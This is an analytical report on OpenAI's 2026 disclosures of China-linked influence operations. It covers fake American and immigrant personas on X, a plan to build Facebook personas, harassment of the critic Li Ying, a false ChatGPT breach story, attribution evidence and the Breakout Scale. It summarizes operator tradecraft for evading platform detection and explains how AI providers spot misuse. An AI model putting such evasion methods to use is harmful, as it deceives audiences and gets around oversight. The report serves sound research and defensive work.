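The term is unflattering in China, where the authorities prosecute some of this work. Wang (2025), in *Police bust online operation boosting posts with fake accounts*, reported that police caught 23 suspects and seized more than 30,000 fake accounts in a case involving over 200 million yuan ($27.4 million). The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* lists AI-driven water armies among the targets of a 2026 government campaign. A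 user who applied the label to their own accounts was probably speaking frankly and not expecting outsiders to read it.

It is unclear from the label who was paying. Water armies work mainly for companies and private individuals, according to Wang and Rice, while people who post on the government's behalf are known as the "50 Cent Party" and are mostly government employees. But the same user also asked for content that would advance pro-PRC narratives, which an ordinary commercial client would be unlikely to order.

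### The request for a monitoring system

The operators also asked ChatGPT to propose a concept for an AI system that would automatically collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media. The system would store logs, download videos so that software could analyze their meaning in bulk, and send warnings about risks.

ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data. According to OpenAI, the answer did not suggest how to collect the data for surveillance. This was the most important omission, because the rest of the system would have nothing to process without that data. It is unclear whether ChatGPT openly declined that part of the request or gave a vague answer. OpenAI reports only a request for a concept and no evidence that anyone built the system.

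China has a large market for such systems. Ohlberg traces much of the demand to a 2016 central government directive that made government units at all levels responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents", such as a wave of online criticism. Police, courts, hospitals and universities now routinely pay companies to track what people write about them and warn them before a complaint spreads.

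Many of these companies also offer to do something about the complaint, which on Chinese platforms usually means censoring it or flooding the discussion with comments. Ohlberg notes that they generally can't censor posts on foreign platforms, so commenting is the main option left. This may be why the same cluster wanted both a monitoring system and large batches of comments, though OpenAI does not connect the two requests.

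Earlier users had made more progress on similar projects. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that would monitor foreign social media, and to fix code apparently meant to run it. The model listed most often in the code as the tool's engine was from Meta, not OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on another user who wanted project plans and promotional materials for a "probe" that would scan six platforms, including X, Facebook and TikTok, for political and religious content. OpenAI saw no sign that either had used its models to do the monitoring.

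## Invented identities, the Facebook plan and avoiding detection

The Data Center Bandwagon posts relied on readers believing that Americans had written them. OpenAI reports that the operators posed as Americans "from a variety of backgrounds", but it doesn't describe the individual X accounts that posted about electricity, so it is unclear what names, photographs or home towns they used. In a discussion that OpenAI (2026) put online two weeks after the announcement, Albert Zhang, an OpenAI investigator, said only that they "looked like Americans".

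OpenAI gives more detail about another set of personas, or invented identities. The operators posed as Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. OpenAI connects these personas with messages to a YouTuber. It gives no example of a fake mother or clerk complaining about a power bill.

### The approach to a YouTuber

The operators wanted a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to talk about that country's "dark side". They asked ChatGPT to write messages to a YouTuber that would encourage the former officer to speak about failures of US policy. OpenAI doesn't name the YouTuber or the former officer, or make clear whether they are the same person. It also doesn't say whether the operators sent the messages or whether anyone replied.

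A YouTuber who hears from a student, a mother and a clerk, all apparently Chinese immigrants hoping for a video about what is wrong with America, may conclude that viewers want one and make it. The video would present a real person's opinions to an existing audience, which most fake accounts lack. A platform can remove the accounts that sent the messages, but it has little reason to remove a video in which someone says what they think.

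Immigrant personas may also have been easier to keep up than native-born ones. Nimmo recalled in the same OpenAI discussion that Chinese operations used to be notorious for their bad English. Around 2018 or 2019, one group posing as Americans posted a YouTube video whose title said something about the water of American democracy failing to hold up a boat. AI has made such mistakes easier to avoid, but a Chinese immigrant writing to a Chinese-speaking YouTuber would not need perfect English anyway. This is a guess at the operators' reasoning, since OpenAI doesn't say what language the messages were in.

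Much of this approach has precedents, although OpenAI thought it "appeared to be a novel tactic". In OpenAI's February 2026 report, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had asked influencers in Japan for support. The user's original plan also suggested sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. In 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of trying to recruit influencers who might be sympathetic.

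Chinese operators had already courted influencers, and at least one had considered writing to public figures under false identities. Combining the two, by having fake immigrants encourage a real influencer to criticize the United States, seems to be new. OpenAI describes only one case, and there is no sign that it worked.

### The harassment of "Teacher Li"

The cluster also targeted overseas critics of the Chinese government. The best known is Li Ying, a Chinese artist in Italy who calls himself "Teacher Li" and whose X account, @whyyoutouzhele, has about two million followers.

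Li began by posting love stories on the Chinese platform Weibo, according to the BBC's *A cartoon cat has been vexing China’s censors*. During the pandemic he started sharing people's accounts of life under lockdown, and the censors blocked him. He opened a new account each time, and moved to Twitter, now X, after the fifty-third was blocked. When protests against the lockdowns spread across China in November 2022, people there sent him footage and news of arrests. He checked and published this material, little of which appeared in China's media.

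Li told the BBC that police had repeatedly questioned his parents and that his Chinese bank accounts had been frozen. He estimated that the authorities had also questioned a few hundred of his followers and told them to unfollow him. When he warned people about this in February 2024, more than 200,000 unfollowed him overnight. Anonymous accounts then sent him crude cartoons of his parents and, because he loves cats, images of cats being tortured. The BBC saw screenshots of the messages but could not establish who was behind them or verify all of Li's claims. The Chinese government did not answer the BBC's questions.

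The Data Center Bandwagon operators asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Li and for short comments insulting him, meant for his team's X account. OpenAI says its models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him, but doesn't say whether the operators got the information, whether ChatGPT wrote any milder comments, or whether insults from this group reached Li. The operators also tried to harass the commentators Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi and the X account @SydneyDaddy1. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT refused to help in those cases or what it produced.

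ChatGPT refused to insult Li but wrote the comments about electricity. The purpose of a request to insult a named person is clear, while a request for a short comment on power prices could come from an American who can't think how to phrase it. Nimmo described this as a gray area, since the request doesn't show who will post the comment. OpenAI therefore relies on investigators like him to look at what an account does over time.

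A refusal also doesn't stop people from getting insults elsewhere. The user in the February report described earlier efforts to harass Li, and OpenAI found an X account that had replied to one of his posts nine times in January 2025 with insults and accusations of spying. It also found Bluesky accounts that seemed to impersonate him. None of the material it found online appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

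### The plan for Facebook

According to their work reports, the operators' longer-term aims were to build lasting, believable accounts and to make attractive content that would reach more people in their "target regions". They intended to keep the accounts going by anticipating how platforms would enforce their rules.

One work report dealt specifically with Facebook. The operators started with the personas, which had to seem real and trustworthy and to have a daily life. Each account would first share lifestyle posts, current affairs, commentary and professional content. This makes sense as a disguise, because a new account that posts only about capacity auctions looks odder than one that has already posted about dinner and the news.

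The accounts would then interact with one another to spread the operators' messages and make it look as if ordinary users were responding. The operators also planned to supplement this unpaid activity with Facebook ads, and to keep testing different topics, formats and audiences to see what worked. They had studied Facebook's groups, pages, hashtags and recommendation systems, which all affect who sees a post.

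The plan was deceptive because the team would invent people and present accounts it controlled as belonging to strangers. Much of the plan otherwise resembled ordinary marketing, since companies also establish a brand, buy ads and test which posts do well.

OpenAI also lists Facebook's reporting mechanisms among the features the operators thought could help them gain influence. This is puzzling because users normally report posts to get them taken down. The operators may have wanted to silence opponents. The user in the February report claimed that colleagues had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that they had sent the reports, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account. The operators behind the Facebook plan may instead have wanted to learn what gets an account reported.

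Hiding political posts among harmless ones is an old idea. In 2019, Nimmo identified a Chinese operation that published four or five unrelated posts, perhaps about a Sichuan dinner or a beautiful mountain, for every political one. He named it Spamouflage, from "spam" and "camouflage". The Facebook plan improved on this because the harmless posts would seem to come from a real person. OpenAI saw signs of "a more sophisticated workflow" in the plan, though running dozens of convincing personas for months would be much harder than writing it.

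### Were they on Facebook at all?

OpenAI's written report contains no Facebook profile, post or ad from the operators. It names only X as a platform where the data-center comments and images appeared. Elsewhere it mentions "multiple social media platforms" without listing them.

OpenAI's staff went further in public. Business Insider, in a copy on Business News Orange County, reported from the June briefing that most of the posts had little or no authentic engagement "on X and also Facebook". Those last words are the reporter's, not OpenAI's, so they could have been a misunderstanding. But two weeks later Nimmo said that "as far as we can tell, they were operating on X and Facebook", and that nobody was really picking up on it.

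CyberScoop's story also supports this. It reported that OpenAI had rated one campaign 1 and the other 2 on a scale of how far influence operations spread. OpenAI's written report gives only the 1, for activity on a single platform, in the half about Tech and Tariffs, so the 2 presumably belongs to Data Center Bandwagon. An operation can get a 2 for being on several platforms even if its posts don't spread.

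The operators probably had some presence on Facebook. It is unclear what they posted there, whether the posts were about data centers, and whether they followed any of the plan. OpenAI doesn't report that they bought an ad. The plan is weak evidence that they did any of this, because people often write plans they never carry out.

The evidence for YouTube is even weaker. CyberScoop names it among the platforms where the operators posed as Americans. OpenAI mentions YouTube only when describing the messages to the YouTuber and some links that the operators had ChatGPT format. Neither shows that they posted videos or comments there.

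### Hiding from OpenAI and from social platforms

The operators had to get past both OpenAI and the social media platforms, and measures aimed at one did little against the other.

| Measure | Whom it was meant to get past | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| VPNs | OpenAI, which doesn't allow access from China | The operators used them |
| Posing as Americans | Readers and social platforms | The operators did this on X |
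| Everyday personas with a posting history | Facebook and its users | Described in the work report on Facebook |
| Accounts interacting as if they were independent | Facebook and its users | Described in the work report on Facebook |
| Backup accounts | Facebook | Described in the work report on Facebook |
| Separated account activity | Facebook | Described in the work report on Facebook |

Backup accounts would let the operators continue after a platform banned some of their other accounts. They hoped that keeping the accounts' activity separate would stop Facebook from linking them. OpenAI calls both measures part of the operators' "workflow", which could mean that they were already in use, but it gives no examples or further detail.

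None of this would have hidden anything from OpenAI, which could read the plan. OpenAI reports only one measure that the operators took against OpenAI itself, which was using VPNs. VPN use is weak evidence of deception on its own, since ordinary people in China also use VPNs to read X.

A VPN doesn't hide what a user types or when. According to Zhang, the operators wrote in Chinese and were active during office hours in Beijing, when most Americans are asleep. OpenAI's investigators said they look at the language of the prompts, the user's time zone and interests, and "what else are you telling the model about yourself". The operators disclosed a great deal about themselves to ChatGPT in their work reports.

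They may have thought of ChatGPT as a word processor and forgotten that OpenAI could read the documents. The user in the February report made the same mistake by asking ChatGPT to polish regular status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI hasn't said whether it first noticed the data-center cluster because of the work reports or found them later.

Nimmo argued that AI is often a disadvantage for such groups, because they adopt it to write better English and in doing so attract the attention of another team of investigators. Nobody had previously reported some of the operations that OpenAI has exposed.

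The operators might have avoided this by running an AI model on their own computers, which would have kept their prompts from going to a foreign company. Chinese developers publish models that can be run this way, and the user in the February report claimed that teams in their province had tried two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI found it "ironic" that the June operators used American AI to attack American AI, and said it could not tell why they did. They may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient.

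### Code for logging in, and clerical work

The operators also asked ChatGPT for code that would log in to social media accounts automatically and manage interactions across several platforms. Logging in to fifty accounts by hand, posting from each and replying to the others would take much of the day.

OpenAI describes these as requests and does not say whether ChatGPT supplied working code or whether the operators ran any. Businesses also use software to manage their accounts, so such a request is not necessarily suspicious on its own. It looks more suspicious from people who had written about how to keep a platform from noticing that their accounts were coordinated.

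OpenAI is clearer that the operators used ChatGPT to process text. They had it extract usernames, which, together with the link and worksheet tasks, suggests that they were compiling lists of accounts or posts. OpenAI doesn't say what the lists were for. They could have covered the operators' own accounts, the people they were targeting, or posts they wanted to show someone as proof of work. The operators could have done most of this in an ordinary spreadsheet, so ChatGPT saved them some time but gave them no new ability.

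Other operations have automated far more. OpenAI's investigators described one from 2024 that used an OpenAI model through its API, which lets software send requests without a person typing them. The operator gave the model a personality and a tweet, had it write a reply, then repeated this with another personality. This appeared to supply replies for hundreds of social media accounts. Because the operation depended on OpenAI, it went offline for about ten weeks when OpenAI banned it. OpenAI reports no automation on this scale for Data Center Bandwagon.

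### How the accounts compared with the plan

The operators wanted accounts that would last, but the ones Clemson researcher Darren Linvill later traced on X posted only two or three times each before X suspended them, according to The Next Web. Most of those posts were links. Three posts about a power auction leave little room for details of a daily life, so readers would have seen very little of any personas the operators had in mind.

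The operators came closer to their aim of producing attractive content, publishing comic strips and edited images that ChatGPT could make in minutes. A believable account history takes longer to build because the posts have to appear over time. This may explain much of the gap between the plan and what happened on X. Unless the operators already had established accounts, they had to choose between posting while people were still talking about the auction and spending months building personas first.

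The comparison isn't entirely fair to the operators, because their detailed plan was for Facebook and the traced accounts were on X. Linvill searched only data from accounts that X had suspended, so his results would miss any that X hadn't suspended. The operators may have had a few longer-lasting accounts that nobody has identified.

OpenAI doesn't date the work reports either. If the operators wrote the Facebook plan before January, they either didn't apply its lessons on X or applied them badly. If they wrote it afterwards, it may have been a response to losing their X accounts so quickly. The plan may also exaggerate how thorough their methods were, because their employer was probably a contractor with government clients to impress.

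Influence operations commonly lose accounts early. The user in the February report recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Takaichi within the first few days. OpenAI found that many of the accounts were created around the time the campaign began, which would have left little time to make them convincing.

A carefully built persona can still be worth the effort. Nimmo contrasted Data Center Bandwagon with a Russian operation that invented a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. The operation placed articles under his name in mainstream media in sub-Saharan Africa, including a big South African newspaper. It needed only one believable person and some editors willing to publish him to reach the newspapers' existing readers.

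## The wider network on X and the evidence on who was behind it

The Data Center Bandwagon operators hid their location from OpenAI, but OpenAI judged that they probably ran social media for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI doesn't explain how it reached this judgment. The work reports are the most likely source, since a document written for a boss or a client tends to show who that is.

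None of this establishes that a client ordered the posts about electricity, and OpenAI doesn't claim that one did. A provincial government could have asked for these posts, or it could have paid for something less specific, such as a presence on American social media, and let the company choose the topics. The team may also have been testing material to show future clients.

The cluster's other targets are weak evidence of who the client was. Few private customers would pay to insult Teacher Li and other critics of the Chinese government, so a government client probably wanted at least that part of the work. But a company can do several jobs from the same ChatGPT accounts, so the rest may have been for someone else. Chinese local authorities do seem to try to influence foreign audiences, so a province could have been the client, though it may seem an unlikely buyer of opinions about an American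 power market. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement in OpenAI's February 2026 report claimed that 300 people in their province ran influence operations on Chinese and foreign platforms.

Investigators sometimes find firmer evidence of government direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a user who ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. In instructions to Claude, the user named senior United Arab Emirates (UAE) officials as the intended recipients of the work, and Anthropic linked the operation to UAE officials with high confidence. OpenAI reports no comparable evidence for the data-center posts.

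Some readers of OpenAI's report went further than OpenAI and tied the operators to the Chinese government. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) in Washington, describes operators "working on behalf of Beijing". OpenAI had written that the case showed "PRC-origin influence operators testing narratives" against AI infrastructure. FDD quotes the words "testing narratives" but attributes the testing to Beijing instead of the operators. CyberScoop was more careful and pointed out that OpenAI did not directly attribute either operation to the Chinese government.

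### The market for "public opinion guidance"

OpenAI considers the data-center activity consistent with a commercial market that supports the Chinese party-state's priorities in "public opinion guidance", which means steering what people say online, often by burying unwanted posts under other ones. OpenAI cites ChinaFile's *Message Control*, for which Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analyzed about 3,100 government procurement notices issued between January 2007 and August 2020.

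In one order, a hospital in Chengdu asked for a team of at least 50 professional commenters. In another, Beijing's High People's Court asked for 10,000 accounts on the platform Weibo and 20,000 on other sites, which would appear to belong to people in 40 cities. The court also wanted software to grade its commenters. A comment of three characters or fewer would earn nothing, and commenters would lose six points for alluding to paid commenting. If the operators OpenAI caught worked under similar rules, they would have had a reason to compile worksheets of links.

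Most of the notices concerned opinion inside China, but some agencies wanted to reach foreigners. The police in Tieling, a small city in the northeast, sought a system for commenting on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from thousands of accounts. ChinaFile also cites a ProPublica investigation that linked more than 10,000 fake Twitter accounts to an internet marketing firm in Beijing. The state-owned China News Service had hired the firm to increase the news service's influence on Twitter. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement, in which a private company works for a state client on a foreign platform.

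ChinaFile's findings make OpenAI's account plausible but do not confirm it. The procurement notices show what agencies wanted to buy, which may differ from what they got, and only a handful describe commenting in detail. Because OpenAI withholds the company's name, nobody outside OpenAI can look for its contracts.

The market seems to have continued after those notices. In *En China, la vigilancia social online es integral y constante*, the political scientist Lynette Ong (2026) describes how the Chinese government resolves "online incidents" with help from companies and private individuals.

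A case involving a French advertising agency shows how hard it is to identify a contractor's clients. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to the agency, LKM Company. The sites took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Some of the content seemed to reflect the interests of customers with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned it. Because Anthropic named the agency, journalists can investigate it further.

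### Police vocabulary in the tariff prompts

OpenAI could not name even a type of employer for the users behind Tech and Tariffs. Its main clue is the language of their prompts, in which they asked for "public opinion risk assessments" about protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai, police-related incidents, traffic enforcement and petitioning (taking complaints to government offices). OpenAI considers this terminology consistent with people associated with China's public security system, which includes the police.

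One user also called its accounts a "water army" and asked for content that would benefit the PRC. OpenAI concluded that the cluster was likely "supporting activities aligned with the interests of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. This wording does not identify who asked for the work.

The vocabulary is good evidence that someone in the cluster monitored public opinion for a Chinese authority, since few other people need a risk assessment about petitioners. It is weaker evidence that the authority was the police. In 2017, the Fuzhou city propaganda department drew up a list of topics to monitor, reproduced by ChinaFile, that included demonstrations, petitioning and traffic management. All three are close to subjects in the prompts. The request about police-related incidents points more clearly to the police, but propaganda officials might worry about those too.

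Even if the police were the customer, the Tech and Tariffs users may have been employees of a contractor rather than police officers, as the Data Center Bandwagon operators probably were. In the contract award notices that ChinaFile studied, public security bodies were the second most common kind of buyer, after propaganda offices. An employee of a private company who writes a risk assessment for the police would naturally use police terms. The mention of Shanghai may indicate where the users or their client were, but OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion.

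### The false claims of a ChatGPT data breach

In late 2025, a set of likely inauthentic X accounts began complaining that someone had compromised their ChatGPT user data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI calls the allegations "entirely false". Nimmo said the breach "never happened", according to CyberScoop.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it ruled out a breach. It is best placed to know whether one happened, but it also has the most to lose if one did. The accounts are a separate reason to doubt the story, because real victims of a breach would be unlikely to appear as a group of new accounts telling variations of it.

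There was no ChatGPT output to match to these accounts, so the only evidence linking them to Tech and Tariffs is their activity on X. OpenAI says they repeatedly interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts and amplified them, and it describes two occasions.

One link is that accounts spreading the breach story also reposted the post alleging that US intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks, which a ChatGPT account in the Tech and Tariffs cluster had generated. OpenAI includes screenshots of one X account doing both. Reposts of a popular post would mean little, but most of the posts OpenAI identified got almost no response, which makes it harder to believe that these accounts found this one by chance.

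On the other occasion, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated, verified X user within a few hours of each other. OpenAI found that all the accounts that had quoted the post appeared inauthentic. This is the best evidence of coordination, because some overlap would be expected if thousands of people had quoted the post. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had said how many accounts quoted the post and what it was about.

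All the accounts that quoted the post were created in late 2025, had few or no followers, and had posted only a few times. These details fit a batch of accounts set up for one job, but spammers also set up new accounts all the time. OpenAI probably used the same details to decide that the accounts were inauthentic, so they add little support to that judgment. X appears to have suspended all of the accounts independently of OpenAI, which supports the view that they were fake but doesn't show who ran them.

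Anthropic had stronger evidence in its French case than OpenAI has for the X accounts. The French case's fake news sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, and their shared hosting led back to a single operator's account. OpenAI reports no shared infrastructure for the X accounts, and their timing, "within a few hours", was much looser.

### One network or one customer?

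The evidence makes it likely that the two sets of X accounts worked together. It is much weaker evidence that the people who asked ChatGPT for cartoons of Trump also came up with the breach story, because someone who controls a few hundred X accounts can use them for several customers. The same accounts could have promoted posts about tariffs for one customer and the breach story for another who wanted to embarrass OpenAI.

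OpenAI allows for this in its most careful sentence, where it concludes only that the breach posts were "likely part of the same X network". Elsewhere it writes more loosely, introducing Tech and Tariffs as a network "discrediting OpenAI" and later referring to "this operation targeting OpenAI", as if the banned ChatGPT users had run all of it.

X could probably test the connection, because it can see login details that OpenAI can't. Its owner, xAI, did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on OpenAI's findings, Raphael Satter reported.

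### The overlap with "Nine-emdash Line"

OpenAI also found a possible connection to an operation it had exposed in October 2025. The X account that posted one of the ChatGPT cartoons of Trump had also posted a cartoon showing Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, taking drugs. An account in the earlier operation had shared a video of the same supposed scene. The Philippine government had already denounced the video as a deepfake or digitally altered.

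OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes this earlier group. Its members used ChatGPT to write posts criticizing Marcos, blaming Vietnam for environmental damage in the South China Sea and attacking Hong Kong's pro-democracy activists. OpenAI named the operation after the "Nine-Dash Line", which marks China's claim to most of that sea, and after the long dashes in the group's AI-written posts.

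OpenAI says the overlap is "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". That seems right, because material reused across operations is weak evidence of who used it last. The group reused hashtags, images and videos from past operations, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, had previously identified some of the videos in another campaign.

A connection is still possible. The Philippine news site Philstar found that some of the Nine-emdash Line accounts on X kept posting after OpenAI banned the group's ChatGPT accounts, and their operators could have moved on to other subjects. But it is equally plausible that two unrelated teams used the same anti-Marcos material.

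### The rare-earth comparison

OpenAI draws on research by ASPI and the American cybersecurity company Mandiant to compare the breach story with a series of attacks on mining companies in 2022. Spamouflage, also known as DRAGONBRIDGE, denigrated the Australian company Lynas Rare Earths over a processing plant it planned to build in Texas. The network then targeted Appia Rare Earths & Uranium in Canada and USA Rare Earth after announcements about new production in North America. OpenAI says ASPI and Mandiant both concluded that the network aimed to harm companies challenging China's dominance in rare earths.

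The comparison shows that accounts linked to China had attacked private companies in a strategic industry before, but not that the same people attacked OpenAI. In 2023, Meta attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. That makes the police vocabulary in the tariff prompts more interesting, but OpenAI reports no technical link between Spamouflage and Tech and Tariffs.

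The motives may also have differed. In 2022, China dominated rare earths and the targeted companies threatened its position, whereas OpenAI acknowledges that the United States leads in AI. The 2022 attackers also reacted to specific plans by those companies, but OpenAI identifies no announcement of its own that might have prompted the breach story.

In some ways the data-center posts resemble the 2022 campaign more closely than the attack on OpenAI does, though OpenAI draws the comparison only for the attack. According to FDD, the accounts in 2022 posed as Texans to encourage opposition to processing plants. The Data Center Bandwagon accounts likewise posed as Americans and complained about what a new industry was costing local people.

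### Does the timing point to Beijing?

OpenAI calls the timing of the breach campaign "notable". The campaign came while President Trump was threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. It also followed the Communist Party's Fourth Plenary Session in October 2025, which adopted recommendations for China's next Five-Year Plan and made AI a strategic priority. OpenAI points out that the campaigns against the mining companies likewise came after the previous plan, published in 2021, had listed advanced rare-earth materials as a priority.

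This evidence is weak. OpenAI dates the start of the breach posts only to "late 2025", so outsiders can't check how soon after the session they appeared. The gap between plan and campaign was about a year for rare earths but at most a couple of months for AI, and a pattern that allows for both gaps is easy to find. Five-Year Plans also cover many industries, and OpenAI doesn't show that companies outside the listed priorities face fewer attacks.

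The tariff announcement explains the posts about tariffs better than the Five-Year Plan does. In mid-October, before the session had finished, the user in OpenAI's February report was already planning to stir up anger in Japan over US tariffs. But a trade dispute doesn't obviously explain a story about stolen ChatGPT data.

The dates would also fit a simpler motive. OpenAI had just published its October 2025 report on Chinese influence operations, and people who run such operations might have wanted to damage its reputation in return. There is no direct evidence for this either.

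### Why use an American model?

OpenAI could not say why both clusters chose American AI. The choice seems odd because documents from the law-enforcement user in OpenAI's February report described operators relying mainly on open-weight (downloadable) models, especially Chinese ones, though OpenAI could not confirm this. According to the documents, those operators used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork.

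That user was polishing those same documents with ChatGPT, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. A team can run one model on its own machines and still use another for convenience. OpenAI also sees only the people who use its products. An operation that used only the Chinese model Qwen would never appear among its banned accounts, so we can't tell from these two clusters which models most operators prefer. A different model, or a person, may have written the text of the breach posts.

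Both June clusters may have used ChatGPT partly because they wanted cartoons. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, the Chinese models that the February user mentioned, write text, and YOLOv8, which the user also named, recognizes objects in images. None of them draws cartoons. But Chinese companies make image generators too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The operators' use of ChatGPT is weak evidence of who they were. Some government buyers in ChinaFile's investigation required contractors to sign confidentiality agreements, and Gansu province described its monitoring system as top secret. Such clients would hardly accept a contractor uploading work reports to an American company. But the user linked to law enforcement also uploaded work reports, so doing this doesn't mark the operators as careless contractors.

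### The Chinese government's response

The Chinese Embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with OpenAI's research. It objected to what it called "groundless attacks or smears against China" and said Beijing wanted AI to be "a force for good and for all", Satter reported. In the remarks Reuters quoted, the embassy did not say whether a Chinese company had run the data-center accounts or whether any provincial government had hired it. OpenAI had not named the company or its clients, so reporters could not ask them directly.

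## How far the posts travelled and who could check

OpenAI judged that neither campaign got much attention from real people, but it published no counts of views, likes or reposts for either. X and Darren Linvill of Clemson University later provided more information about the data-center posts. X disclosed very little about the accounts, even though it had internal data on them. Linvill shared what he found, but he had much less access than X.

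### How the Breakout Scale works

OpenAI rated the operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo invented the scale and, according to CyberScoop, also wrote OpenAI's report. Nimmo (2020) argued in *The Breakout Scale* that investigators can rarely measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, because they don't know what the operators wanted to achieve and would need opinion polls from before, during and after the campaign. Even with those polls, many other things affect what people think about a large political subject.

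But a message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and investigators can often follow it from one audience to the next. The scale is therefore based on whether a message spreads from where the operators first posted it into new communities, which Nimmo calls a breakout.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign on Twitter in 2017 that died out within a couple of hours |
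| Two | One platform with a breakout, or several platforms without one | Spamouflage's early posts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, which drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts on more than one | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before mainstream media covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media pick up the content | Tweets from Russian accounts that the *Los Angeles Times* embedded in a story in 2017 |
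| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat the message | The musician Roger Waters falsely calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group "fake" |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led senior officials to resign |

The number of posts does not affect the rating. The Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and was still rated Category One, so the Tech and Tariffs operators' bulk orders for comments would not have raised their rating.

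A high rating does not prove that an operation worked, either. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, secretly organized two opposing rallies in Houston and invited those attending one of them to bring guns. Nimmo puts this in Category Six because of the danger. But fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo first assumed the operation had succeeded, but later called that assumption "questionable at best".

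### One rating or two

OpenAI's written report contains only one rating, Category One, in the half about Tech and Tariffs. The company's separate case study on Data Center Bandwagon has no impact section or rating. Because the report covers both campaigns and describes both as failures, a reader could easily assume the rating also applies to the data-center posts.

The score of 2 that CyberScoop reported presumably belongs to Data Center Bandwagon, whose operators seem to have been on both X and Facebook. A 2 can also mean that an operation reached new communities on a single platform, which would be a modest success. CyberScoop rules this out by saying that both scores indicate no meaningful engagement from the intended audience. The discrepancy therefore concerns where the operators were active more than how many people they reached. OpenAI could have avoided the confusion by printing both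 ratings.

The operators of Tech and Tariffs had asked ChatGPT for articles and for content in several languages, some of which could have ended up on news sites or other platforms. The operation's Category One rating implies that OpenAI traced their output only to X.

### What a low rating can miss

The scale works best for operations that aim to reach as many people as possible. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper that proposes an alternative, argues that the scale is less useful when an operation doesn't need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic's April 2025 call for new ways to assess operations built on "relationship building and community integration".

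Data Center Bandwagon had elements of both kinds. The posts about electricity prices carried hashtags and were evidently meant to spread, so a low rating is good evidence that they failed. It is weaker evidence that the long-term plan for Facebook failed. An account that shares pictures of dinner for six months before it mentions politics would get a low rating during that time whether the plan was failing or still at an early stage.

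Measurements of public posts would also miss any messages the operators sent to the YouTuber. If the YouTuber had started planning a video in response, nobody relying on those measurements would have noticed until it came out. OpenAI reports no such video, but its statement that it found no evidence of "meaningful breakout" covers only what its investigators could find.

### What X disclosed

X made its announcement on 27 August 2026, eleven weeks after OpenAI's report. According to the statement quoted by Fox Business, 200 of the roughly 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" in the bot farm, or about 0.1%, had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" about American AI and energy policy.

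X published little besides a few screenshots and named no accounts or operators. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X also gave no engagement or reach figures, and no details about the accounts' ties to China or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

The 200 accounts are hard to interpret without information about those other accounts. DiResta asks whether they belonged to a dedicated campaign against data centers or whether data centers were one theme in a much larger spam operation. A dedicated campaign would suggest that somebody cared about American power prices. If the farm also posted about many unrelated subjects, such as cryptocurrency and celebrities, 200 accounts on data centers would be very weak evidence of its owners' priorities.

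X also did not make clear what it had done with the accounts. Its statement about suspending accounts that break its authenticity policy only described its general rules. TechRadar took this to mean that X had suspended the accounts, while Axios reported that it was unclear what action X would take. Linvill found at least some of the accounts in an archive of suspended accounts, so those had been suspended some time earlier.

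The announcement probably concerned the same campaign that OpenAI reported. Some of its screenshots matched OpenAI's, and Linvill called the two disclosures "very, very clearly connected", according to The Next Web. TechRadar, by contrast, called OpenAI's case a "similar operation" which implied that X's "isn't alone". Adding the two together would probably count at least some accounts twice.

### What Linvill found

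Linvill took the hashtag #capacityauction from X's screenshots and searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended accounts. The obscure hashtag helped, because a common one such as #datacenters would have returned posts by many real people.

The search found 90 posts, all from January 2026. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He thought X had probably suspended them before they could gain any followers, and he called the affair a "non-story". Business Insider saw his spreadsheet. The Next Web reported these figures from Business Insider's article without seeing the spreadsheet.

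The accounts reportedly posted two or three times each, but 90 posts from 59 accounts is only about 1.5 each, and the average would be lower if there were more than 59 accounts. The most likely explanation is that the accounts also published posts without the hashtag. The search would not have counted those, so the 90 would include only the posts about the auction.

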